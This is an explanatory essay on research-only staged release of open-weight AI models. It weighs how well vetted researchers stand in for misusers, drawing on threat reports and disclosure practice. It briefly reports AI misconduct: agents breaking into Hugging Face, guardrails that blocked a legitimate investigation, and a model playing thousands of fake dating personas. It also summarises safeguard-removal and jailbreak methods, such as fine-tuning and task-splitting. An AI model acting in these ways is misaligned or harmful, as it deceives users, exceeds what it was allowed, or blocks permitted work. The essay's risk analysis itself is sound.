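# What vetted researchers' use of model weights can reveal about public misuse

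## What is a research-only stage, and what is it meant to show?

A research-only stage is a period in which an AI developer lets approved researchers, and no one else outside the company, use a model's weights before it decides whether to publish them. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They determine its output for a given input, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and change it. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights. Many people call such models "open source", usually wrongly. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and without the code that trained them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

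With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and people use the model on its servers, through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer can see this use and stop it, an arrangement called monitored access. Publishing the weights permanently ends monitored access, so a developer might want a trial period first. It hopes to learn from the trial how misusers (people who use a model to cause harm on purpose) would behave, but it picks participants because it trusts them not to misuse the model.

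### Why a release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, which the company cannot roll back in the same way. OpenAI could take down the official copy, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* counts as a way to slow the spread, but people who already have the file can keep it and pass it on. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, recounts that the French developer Mistral published one of its models over BitTorrent,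 a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it.

Safeguards, meaning anything that should stop a model from helping with harm, are also easy to remove once someone has the weights. Some are separate from the model, such as filters that scan requests and answers, and a person who runs the model at home can leave them out. The developer trains others into the model, chiefly the habit of refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen examples, can undo these. The UK AI Security Institute says a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to defeat current methods. Casper and colleagues say the best tamper-resistant training withstands several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when independent testers attack it, and that even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

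The Institute and its partners found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data could make a model more than ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. But Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them when given a text containing the answer.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses sight of how people use it. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company could find and ban the accounts partly because Claude runs on a closed system that it oversees. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can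 monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this on a downloaded copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places the remaining controls mainly with the platforms that distribute models and the firms that build on them.

### Staging by size and staging by audience

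In a research-only stage, a developer gives the full model to a few researchers before releasing it to everyone. This stages the release by audience. "Staged release" can also mean staging by size, where a developer publishes smaller, weaker versions before the full model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.

Staging by size releases a weaker model to the whole public, including people who will misuse it, so the developer sees real behaviour but has to guess whether the larger model will allow something the smaller one could not. Staging by audience lets a chosen group examine the full model, but the developer has to guess how people outside that group will act. A current proposal, *Position* (2025), also relies on small models resembling large ones. It would require leading laboratories to publish small "analog" versions of their models, with weights, within one to three months of deploying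 the full ones. The small models are meant for oversight and safety research, and they don't give advance warning about the full models, which are already in use by then.

Developers also stage access to closed models by audience. Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its newest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to a "small group of trusted partners" whom the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI kept the weights, so it could have corrected a mistake in widening access, whereas a developer cannot undo the public release of an open-weight model.

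At least one major open-weight developer has written staged release into its rules. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese news report of December 2026, describes DeepSeek's new three-level policy. The company may publish the weights of a model weaker than the best existing open-weight model. If a model matches or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the world's best, DeepSeek must test it with its guardrails off and consider a staged release before opening the weights. If a model matches or beats the world's best, DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can show a sufficient margin of safety. The middle level only requires DeepSeek to consider staging, so the company can decide against it.

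### What researchers receive, and what vetting checks

Research access takes three main forms, and they differ in what the researcher can try and in what the developer can watch.

The fullest form of access is a download under an agreement. The researcher holds the weights and can do anything to them that the public could do after release, including removing the safeguards. The developer sees none of this work unless the researcher reports back, and a copy of the weights exists outside the company. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose this kind of access for models that exceed safety thresholds but have clear scientific value. They base it on dbGaP and the UK Biobank, two biomedical data repositories that admit only trusted users and hold them to security standards.

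Alternatively, the developer keeps the weights and lets researchers study the model's internals on its servers. Access to internals is called "white-box" access, and it matters because some weaknesses can't be seen from inputs and outputs alone. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites a finding that refusals depend on a single direction in a model's internal activity, so anyone who can edit that activity can switch refusals off. The company argues that researchers found this only because they had open weights to study. A hosted arrangement can permit such work to the extent that the host exposes the right internals. Özcan and colleagues also describe a more restrictive version, a sandbox in which people experiment with the model without access to the raw weights.

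The remaining form is fine-tuning on the provider's servers, where researchers send training examples and get to use the changed model while the weights stay on the servers. A provider that blocks harmful training data keeps its service safe but learns little about what people would do without the block. Casper and colleagues therefore expect a developer who uses such a service as a step towards open weights to leave the data mostly unrestricted, to observe more realistic misuse. They reason that malicious users would then have little cause to disguise what they are doing. That seems right as far as avoiding a filter is concerned, but malicious users may still disguise their activity because the provider can read their data and knows which account sent it.

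Engineers have also proposed splitting a model between the user's device and the developer's server, tying it to particular hardware, or encrypting it. None of these methods is ready to be used for a research stage with a large model. For example, existing tools for running encrypted models can handle tens of millions of parameters (a model's individual weights), while one version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion.

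Vetting usually checks who the applicants are, which institution backs them, and what they plan to do with the model. If they will hold the weights themselves, their ability to keep them secure also matters. Applicants then normally sign an agreement that sets the terms of use, though how effective such agreements are is uncertain. NTIA says that licence restrictions can be hard to enforce, and Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. Those were public licences, however, and a developer has a better chance of enforcing terms against a few dozen named people.

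### From access to harm in five steps

Getting hold of a model is only part of misusing it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, refer to earlier work that treats misuse as a chain in which the harm comes after release. For the purpose of judging a research-only stage, the chain has five steps:

1. Someone wants to cause harm.
2. That person gets the model.
3. They can make it do the task.
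4. They carry the plan out.
5. The defences against it fail.

A fraudster might want to mass-produce scam messages telling a hundred thousand people, each in their own language, that their bank account is locked and they must click a link. Experiments on the weights can't show whether such people exist, how many there are, or whether they would choose this model over another. Those are facts about the public, and researchers can consult crime figures to investigate them.

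Next, the fraudster has to get the model. During the research-only stage, he can do so only through a leak or a false application. After release he can download it, though Solaiman and colleagues stress that a model can be available without being accessible. They estimated in early 2025 that running the largest Llama 3.1 model locally took at least $200,000 worth of processors, while a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer. Researchers can measure such requirements well, but they cannot measure what other people will build once the weights are out, which may matter more to a fraudster with no technical skill. For example, people have used image models to build simple applications for making fake intimate pictures, and minors have been both users and victims of these applications.

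Researchers can reliably test whether a model can be made to do the task. They can try to get past its refusals through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model produce harmful output or behaviour), or remove the refusals by fine-tuning. They can then run a capability test, which measures how well the model does a defined task, on the resulting messages. They can also estimate what the work would cost. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million tokens (word fragments) of output for its hosted v3 model, so generating 5,000 scam messages of 200 tokens each would cost about a dollar.

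But to make money from the messages, the fraudster also needs addresses, accounts to send from, a convincing website and a way to collect payments without getting caught. Researchers can test parts of this, for example by comparing volunteers who have the model with volunteers who have only ordinary tools. The difference in how well the two groups do is the model's uplift. The rest depends on whether real fraudsters have the accomplices and patience for it.

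Finally, the messages must get past spam filters, bank controls and recipients' suspicion. A researcher can run sample messages through a filter and count how many pass. The back-and-forth that follows, as fraudsters reword blocked messages and banks respond, happens only in public use.

It helps to write this as a product. Let $N$ be the number of people who want to run such a scam, and let $a$, $c$, $e$ and $f$ be the shares who get through each later step, out of those who reached it. The number of successful scams is then

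$$H = N \cdot a \cdot c \cdot e \cdot f$$

A research-only stage is most informative about $c$. Suppose researchers establish that nine in ten fraudsters could get usable messages from the model. If $N$ might be 100 or 10,000, the estimate of $H$ still ranges over a factor of 100. But if $c$ is near zero because almost nobody can make the model do the task, even with its safeguards removed, the other terms hardly matter. So the stage is better at ruling out a harm than at predicting how much of it there will be.

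Even a good estimate of $H$ would not be enough to decide whether to release the weights, because fraudsters already have tools. The decision depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technology already allow. NTIA compares a release with closed models, non-AI tools such as search engines, and models whose weights are already public. For scam messages, the added risk may be small. But NTIA also warns that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

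### The case for the stage and the case against

The argument for staging is that a developer can never take a release back, so anything it learns beforehand is worth more than the same thing learned a week later. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the same argument about every action before release. If researchers find a flaw during the stage, the developer can retrain the model, delay it or keep it closed. NTIA says staging gives safety research time and lets risks at one stage become apparent before access grows. It also describes the alternative, in which the evidence that would have justified holding a model back emerges only after its release. Supporters add that defenders can use the time to patch their systems before attackers get access.

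There are two groups of sceptics. The first worries about misuse and fears that a stage will reassure developers and the public without teaching them much. A developer can announce that vetted researchers spent three months with the model and found nothing alarming, and the public may conclude that the model is safe, even though the researchers tested only one or two of the five steps. Casper and colleagues favour staging, but they warn that without common standards for testing modified models, evaluators may miss harmful uplift and developers may game the tests with superficial safeguards.

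Other sceptics worry about the delay. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter defending open weights, which argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform that hosts many open models, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on leading closed models treated the investigation as an attack. But the letter opposes prohibition, which differs from a few months of testing. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* is more relevant to delay. It complains that American open releases are one-off events that nobody can plan around, but it recommends a predictable schedule with an independent risk evaluation before each release. So the objection is strongest against stages with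 no fixed end.

It also matters more the faster the field moves. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate from July 2026 that the cyber capabilities of the leading open-weight models trail those of the best closed ones by only four to seven months. Thinking Machines, which favours staging, accepts that the stages must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to remain relevant. Yet NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. A stage long enough for the slower research could still be running when another developer publishes an equally capable model.

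## How do vetted researchers differ from people who would misuse a model?

The results of a research-only stage apply better to misusers the more closely the researchers resemble them. Most public evidence about misusers comes from threat reports, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe people they caught misusing their closed models.

### Who appears in the threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Those involved include suspected state-backed groups, profit-seeking criminals, spyware sellers, propaganda institutions and individuals with a political cause. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A Chinese hacking group included two undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive security. A politically motivated French-speaking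 hacker, working alone, took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

People who misuse models vary in skill as well as in aims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 and found that technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Anthropic could therefore infer little from a user's skill about how dangerous their use of the model was. However, the score reflects the company's own view of how worrying a case is and doesn't measure the damage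 done.

People who misused models often asked for ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that scammers mainly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and make social media content. One scam centre, probably in Myanmar, also used it to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. When a Russian-speaking malware developer asked for harmful code outright, the model refused, so he asked for harmless-looking pieces and probably assembled them elsewhere. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 69% used Claude to develop tools for an attack, but only 6.5% used it to get from one computer to others inside a network (lateral movement).

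Most people who misuse models already had an operation and added AI to it. OpenAI saw this repeatedly in 2025 and found no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. Many also use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but status reports that the user later asked it to edit suggest that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT.

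Attackers' use of AI is changing quickly. According to Sandra Joyce, who heads Google Threat Intelligence, attackers used Google's Gemini mostly to save time until early 2025. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described attackers using malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes a move to "industrial-scale" use. Google has also found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that Google believes was developed with AI. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year they studied and 56% in the second, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

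These reports cover only people the companies caught, and the companies mostly catch people on services they monitor. Google's reports are a partial exception, because they also draw on its investigations of break-ins at other organisations. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones and aren't typical, and Guru and colleagues selected accounts they had enough detail about.

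Someone who runs an open-weight model at home appears in a developer's account records only if they also use that developer's closed model. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), people probably based in China asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The code referred most often to a small version of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI couldn't see whether or where anyone ran it. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models, so the ban didn't stop it. The threat reports therefore have the least information about people who run open-weight models, the group that matters most for a decision about open weights.

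### Five differences and their effects

The table compares a typical vetted researcher with the misusers in these reports. An approved group that included former police officers or fraud investigators would match the misusers more closely on some rows.

| | Vetted researchers | Misusers | Likely effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Find and document a weakness | Make money, spy, persuade or intimidate | Understates dull but useful forms of misuse |
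| Technical skill | Usually high | From beginner to state team | Overstates what novices can do |
| Knowledge of the trade | Often slight | Often years of practice | Understates what established offenders can do |
| Money and time | Good equipment, a few weeks or months | Uneven funds, no deadline | Overstates what poor offenders can do, understates persistent ones |
| Legal and ethical limits | Stop before anyone is hurt | Carry on and learn from victims | Understates what happens after the model has done its part |

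A researcher succeeds by finding something worth reporting, and one alarming answer in a hundred attempts can be enough, while a fraudster needs something that works cheaply every day. Researchers may therefore spend weeks on a dramatic failure that no criminal would bother with, and never test the translation and bookkeeping that scam centres rely on. When a model translates well, researchers have no failure to report.

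**Technical skill.** A machine-learning engineer might fine-tune away a model's refusals, connect it to hacking tools and get it to break into a test network, while a beginner with the same weights might not even get the model to run. The engineer's result would then overstate what the beginner could do on the day of release.

The gap between what experts and novices can do with a model shrinks over time, because novices can use what experts build. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-backed group that had set up Claude to carry out attacks largely by itself. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of the set-up. So an expert's result may be a fair guide to what novices will do within a year of a model's release, even if it is a poor guide to what they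 will do in the first week.

**Knowledge of the trade.** Machine-learning experts usually know less about crime and espionage than the people who carry them out. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report broke into companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels to reach travellers connected with Ukraine. Another attacker, suspected of belonging to the extortion collective ShinyHunters, claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he was also extorting. A machine-learning laboratory would be unlikely to think of either scheme, so its tests would not measure how much a model could help with them.

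A university may have more computing power than a lone offender could afford, and results that depend on that power will overstate the risk from lone offenders. But offenders also steal resources they can't buy. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use someone's paid account.

The difference in time probably matters more. A research project ends on schedule, whether or not the team has found a way to make the model useful for a crime. Scammers whom OpenAI bans very often try to start again with a few changes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a Philippine marketing company that flooded social media with political comments and apparently tried several times to get back in after a ban. Some criminals are also persistent in trying to reach models before release. Anthropic describes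 a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. He failed, but researchers who hold unreleased weights would be an obvious target for someone like him.

**Legal and ethical limits.** Researchers can't defraud a pensioner or break into a hospital to see how well a model helps, so they stop where AI use seems to become most dangerous. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk attacker than lateral movement. Researchers can practise it on a simulated network, but a simulation usually lacks employees who notice something odd and respond.

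With the developer's permission, vetted researchers can ask for harmful output openly, while a misuser on a monitored service has to disguise each request. Researchers lose this advantage once the weights are public, because misusers can then ask openly too.

### A scam operation

In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and talked with at least 25,000 real people, who paid to keep the conversations going. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to people the studio had hired, who made the live video calls and followed users back on social media, which Claude couldn't do. The studio also programmed the apps to behave differently while Apple and Google were reviewing them.

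If researchers had received the weights of a similar model three months before release, with instructions to assess the risk of romance scams, they would probably have asked it for manipulative messages, counted the refusals, fine-tuned the model to stop refusing and then rated the results. The studio did not need to do any of this. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments. In the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude stayed in character practically every time. The developer would have learned almost nothing about this operation from a refusal rate for openly fraudulent requests.

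The researchers would also have missed most of what made such a business work. In a Cambodian scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", the organisers bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI thinks this targeting was a key reason people responded. A chatbot acting as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to the messaging app Telegram, where a "mentor" pressed them to pay for a series of tasks. Staff calculated how much to demand from each man at the end. The scammers had separate departments for finding victims, receiving them and supervising the work. Researchers who know little about fraud would underestimate what such an organisation could do with even a mediocre model.

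Researchers could also make the opposite mistake if they measured how persuasive the messages were and assumed that every fraudster would do equally well. OpenAI saw posts from a single AI-written batch for an influence operation get anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands, depending largely on which account posted them. The Philippine company posted thousands of comments, and OpenAI found none that got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. In the previous section's product, $c$ (the share of people who can make the model do the task) is close to 1 for scam messages. Most of the uncertainty is in $e$ (the share who carry the plan out), which depends on staff, advertising and accounts.

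Even a company that can read the scammers' conversations has trouble measuring the harm. OpenAI used what the Date Bait scammers typed to estimate that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but it couldn't verify either figure.

### A biological threat

In biology, people worry that a novice might use a model to recreate a known weapon, or that a trained scientist might use one to make something worse. Vetted biologists are a bad stand-in for the novice. They recognise wrong answers and can supply steps the model leaves out, so their success overstates what an untrained person could achieve. Trials that give the model to novices can partly correct for this.

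Vetted biologists resemble the trained scientist much more closely, at least in skill. All five biological cases in Anthropic's report involve working scientists, and the company doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters limited him to its weakest models, and the company thinks they gave mainly clerical help. In another case, someone used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

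These cases include no novices, so they don't show whether a novice could succeed. They do show that vetting is difficult in biology, because a dangerous researcher can look the same as an approved one on an application form. A scam centre would fail a check of its affiliation and purpose, but a scientist in a weapons programme might have a respectable institution and a plausible medical reason for the work. Anthropic remarks that openly malicious actors are often unsophisticated, since capable ones hide their malice. The scientist may not even know that the work is for weapons. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed that they were doing basic or defensive science.

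Vetted researchers also won't take some steps that people who would misuse a model might. A responsible biologist won't make a more dangerous virus to find out whether a model's plan works, so the evidence is normally limited to experts' opinions of the plan. The research can therefore overstate or understate the risk. A plan that impresses reviewers may contain an error that would make it fail in the laboratory, which would mean the research overstates the risk, but a state programme could find the error and try again.

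A weapons case in Anthropic's report shows how that might happen. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired one. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. Still, a reviewer who judged only the first design would have missed the group's ability to learn from its failure. A biological programme with a laboratory and several years could learn in the same way.

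Developers also have fewer chances to correct a wrong estimate of biological misuse than of scams. They can check their estimates for scams against thousands of victims and police reports, but a biological attack may never happen, or the first one may be a catastrophe.

### Can researchers imitate misusers?

A developer might ask vetted researchers to imitate criminals, as security testers already do. This works well when the criminals' method is known. For example, MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 malicious actions in their data to its categories, and a research team could work through the same catalogue.

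Researchers can also copy tricks for getting past safeguards. In Anthropic's report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian attacker but was less consistent when he split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. A tester could repeat that in an afternoon. The same report describes an AI company that sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning, and then used the successful ones on a larger scale. Researchers can run this kind of search equally well, and having the weights gives them more techniques to try.

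It is much harder to imitate how misusers choose their goals. Because ATT&CK lists past methods, it had no entries for the behaviour that set the most dangerous attackers apart, such as letting an AI link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. The models themselves also give misusers new goals. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole its customers' real Claude accounts to sell on. The scheme was profitable only because access to AI had become valuable enough to steal. A researcher working before a model's release has to guess what will be profitable, without the evidence that criminals can wait for.

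A short project also cannot reproduce years of trial and error against real people. The Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it was no longer detected. Researchers could build the same loop in a laboratory and run it against current antivirus software, but they would still lack the group's experience of which officials open which emails.

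Fraudsters adapt to events that nobody can schedule for a research stage. OpenAI says Cambodian scammers told ChatGPT to leave out long dashes after people online began to treat them as a sign of AI writing. It also says that after WhatsApp banned another operation's fake investment groups, the operators wrote messages blaming a competitor for false reports. Neither trick is difficult, but a research team would have no reason to try them before seeing the public's reaction or WhatsApp's ban.

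A developer therefore learns more when researchers succeed in imitating misuse than when they fail. If researchers get a method to work, misusers may find it too. A failure shows only that those researchers couldn't do it with the time and knowledge they had.

### Would thousands of public users find more?

Even perfect imitators would be few in number. Suppose that a share $p$ of people would discover a certain way of misusing a model if they tried. If $n$ people try independently, the chance that at least one of them discovers it is

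$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If one person in a thousand would find a particular way to misuse a model, a group of 50 vetted researchers has about a 5% chance of finding it, while 5,000 members of the public have a more than 99% chance. On these numbers, a small vetted group would be of little use for finding misuses this rare.

Researchers aren't a random sample of the public. For a weakness inside the model, such as a way to switch off its refusals, an expert might have a one in twenty chance of success. If fifty experts searched independently, at least one would find it about 92% of the time. Researchers with the same training tend to try the same things, so the true figure would be lower. For a scheme that requires knowledge none of them has, each researcher's chance may be close to zero, and inviting more people like them would hardly help.

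Most members of the public wouldn't add much either, because most misusers do similar things. Guru and colleagues found that the most common techniques barely changed over the year they studied. Most of the scammers' requests to OpenAI's models were for simple tasks such as translation. A few dozen well-chosen researchers could cover these uses. A large public matters mainly because it includes a few unusual people whom others can copy. The state-backed group of November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts with low scores. It stood out because it had connected those techniques so that Claude could run most of the attack. A small team might know all 30 techniques but never combine them that way.

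For a developer choosing which researchers to approve, a variety of backgrounds therefore matters more than the number of researchers. Once several machine-learning laboratories have the weights, another one will mostly repeat their searches. Someone who has spent ten years investigating fraud may be worse at removing the model's refusals, but is more likely to ask whether the model could run a dating app with its refusals still in place.

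## Do researchers report problems and keep to the terms of access?

A vetted researcher who finds that a model will help with a crime has good reasons to tell someone. The finding can become a paper that builds the researcher's reputation, and a developer is more likely to invite back a researcher who has been useful. Many researchers also think they have a duty to report what they find. A misuser has no such reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) once they learn of it. A fraudster who reported a jailbreak would therefore probably lose the use of it.

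A research-only stage can give a developer information that misusers wouldn't volunteer. But researchers don't report everything, and sometimes a recipient breaks the terms by passing the model on.

### What an access agreement can ask for

OpenAI wrote an early set of access terms for GPT-2. While it published smaller versions of the model in 2019, it let four research organisations study the full version before release. In August it named them as Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. It said a partner's findings could change its plan to publish the full model.

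*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises OpenAI's agreement with its research partners. A partner could use the model only for purposes listed in its own copy of the contract, and couldn't share it or use it commercially. The partner had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and, at the end, submit a written report on its work and any key discoveries. It had to send OpenAI each manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and it needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

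The reporting terms are useful to a developer because a researcher who has to describe the work every four weeks will probably mention failed attempts, which might never appear in a journal. The publication clause is narrower than a general veto, but OpenAI judged what counted as a safety ground, and outsiders could not know what it refused. OpenAI did allow at least one uncomfortable study to be published. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing, and their account, which names many of the texts they used, appeared as an appendix to OpenAI's report.

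Unlimited liability is harder to defend. A large university might accept it after a few months of legal negotiation, but a small charity that knows a lot about fraud might not take the risk. Solaiman and colleagues mention "extensive negotiation" and thank prospective partners whether or not they signed. They don't say why some talks failed, but terms like these could exclude people whose knowledge the developer lacks.

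### Which findings go missing

A team that gets a model to write working malware has a paper. A team that tries for two months and fails has much less to show, and may never write it up. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $r$ the share of successes that researchers report, and $q$ the share of failures that they report. The success rate among reported attempts is then

$$\frac{s\,r}{s\,r + (1 - s)\,q}$$

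Suppose 40 teams try to get a certain kind of harmful help from a model, and four succeed. If all four publish, but only nine of the other 36 do, readers see four successes in 13 attempts, a success rate of 31% when the true rate is 10%. These figures are invented, but published results will overstate the success rate whenever researchers are more likely to report successes than failures.

Unreported failures matter a great deal in a research-only stage, because a developer that wants to rule out a harm needs evidence that competent people tried hard to cause it and failed.

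Cornell's work on GPT-2 shows that alarming and less alarming results can be published in different places. The magazine *Foreign Affairs* published the finding that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The finding that making the model larger brought diminishing returns in how well its text passed for human writing appeared in an appendix to OpenAI's report. This is only one case, but a policymaker is more likely to read the magazine than the appendix.

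Developers leave similar gaps in what they publish. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report on what happens when someone tampers with the weights. As they point out, a missing report doesn't prove that a developer did nothing. The other nine developers may have run tests and found no problem, found a problem and not reported it, or not tested at all.

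*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers who worry that a company will close their accounts or sue them. As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. In a talk of the same name, Longpre said researchers may also fear hurting their chances of a job at these companies.

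Much of this evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that it leaves out people whom the risks had already deterred from such research, so it may understate the problem. But people with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk, which could overstate it.

Fear changes what researchers test as well as what they report. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers may test mild prompts rather than dangerous ones, and text rather than images or tool use. A developer could then receive a long list of minor problems and conclude that the model has no major ones.

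Holding the weights removes part of this fear, because researchers can run the model on their own machines without an account to lose. Longpre and colleagues found that much independent research used Llama 2 for this reason. But a vetted researcher can still lose a place in the next research stage. Researchers who hope to keep their access have a reason to report problems and to describe them gently. Longpre and colleagues also report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its access programmes. A developer that selects researchers through personal connections will tend to get friendly reports.

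If a researcher discovers a reliable way to get help with a biological weapon, the responsible course is to tell the developer and not publish the method. The developer can then consider the finding when deciding what to do, but outsiders can't check whether its decision was sound. Researchers also don't always tell the developer. Longpre and colleagues say that, without clear guidance, some researchers delay disclosure or share their results only with close contacts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, many don't report flaws at all, or tell one developer but not the others.

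In the example of the 40 teams, suppose the two most serious successes stay secret. The public now sees two successes in 11 attempts, or 18%, which is closer to the true rate of 10% than the earlier 31%. But the public record is worse, because it leaves out the most worrying findings. A developer can't correct for these distortions by adjusting the reported success rate. It needs to know what each team tried, including what the team decided not to publish.

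Some tests may also be illegal, because in some jurisdictions knowingly generating certain images is a crime, even to test a model. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers may therefore have no lawful way to test directly for a misuse that is already widespread.

### Legal protection and shared reporting

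Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments for developers. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to penalise their accounts and offers an appeal if it suspends one by mistake. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The protection depends on how people behave, so a criminal gains nothing by claiming to be a researcher. It covers only civil claims by the developer, so it wouldn't make the illegal image tests lawful.

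The authors also want universities and other trusted bodies to help decide who gets access, as the University of Michigan has done for Meta's social media data. Each body would be responsible for misuse traced to its API keys. That works for a hosted model, but downloaded weights run without an API key, so their misuse can't be traced this way.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later proposal by Longpre and other researchers, deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. MIT News lists its three main measures: a standard form for reporting flaws, company systems for receiving the reports, and a way to share flaws between developers. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) explains that the form borrows from software security and should make flaws easier to reproduce and to rank by urgency. Sharing could help when a weakness in one open-weight model also exists in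 another. But a team that found no flaws would have nothing to report, so these measures would do little about missing null results unless the form also asked for unsuccessful attempts.

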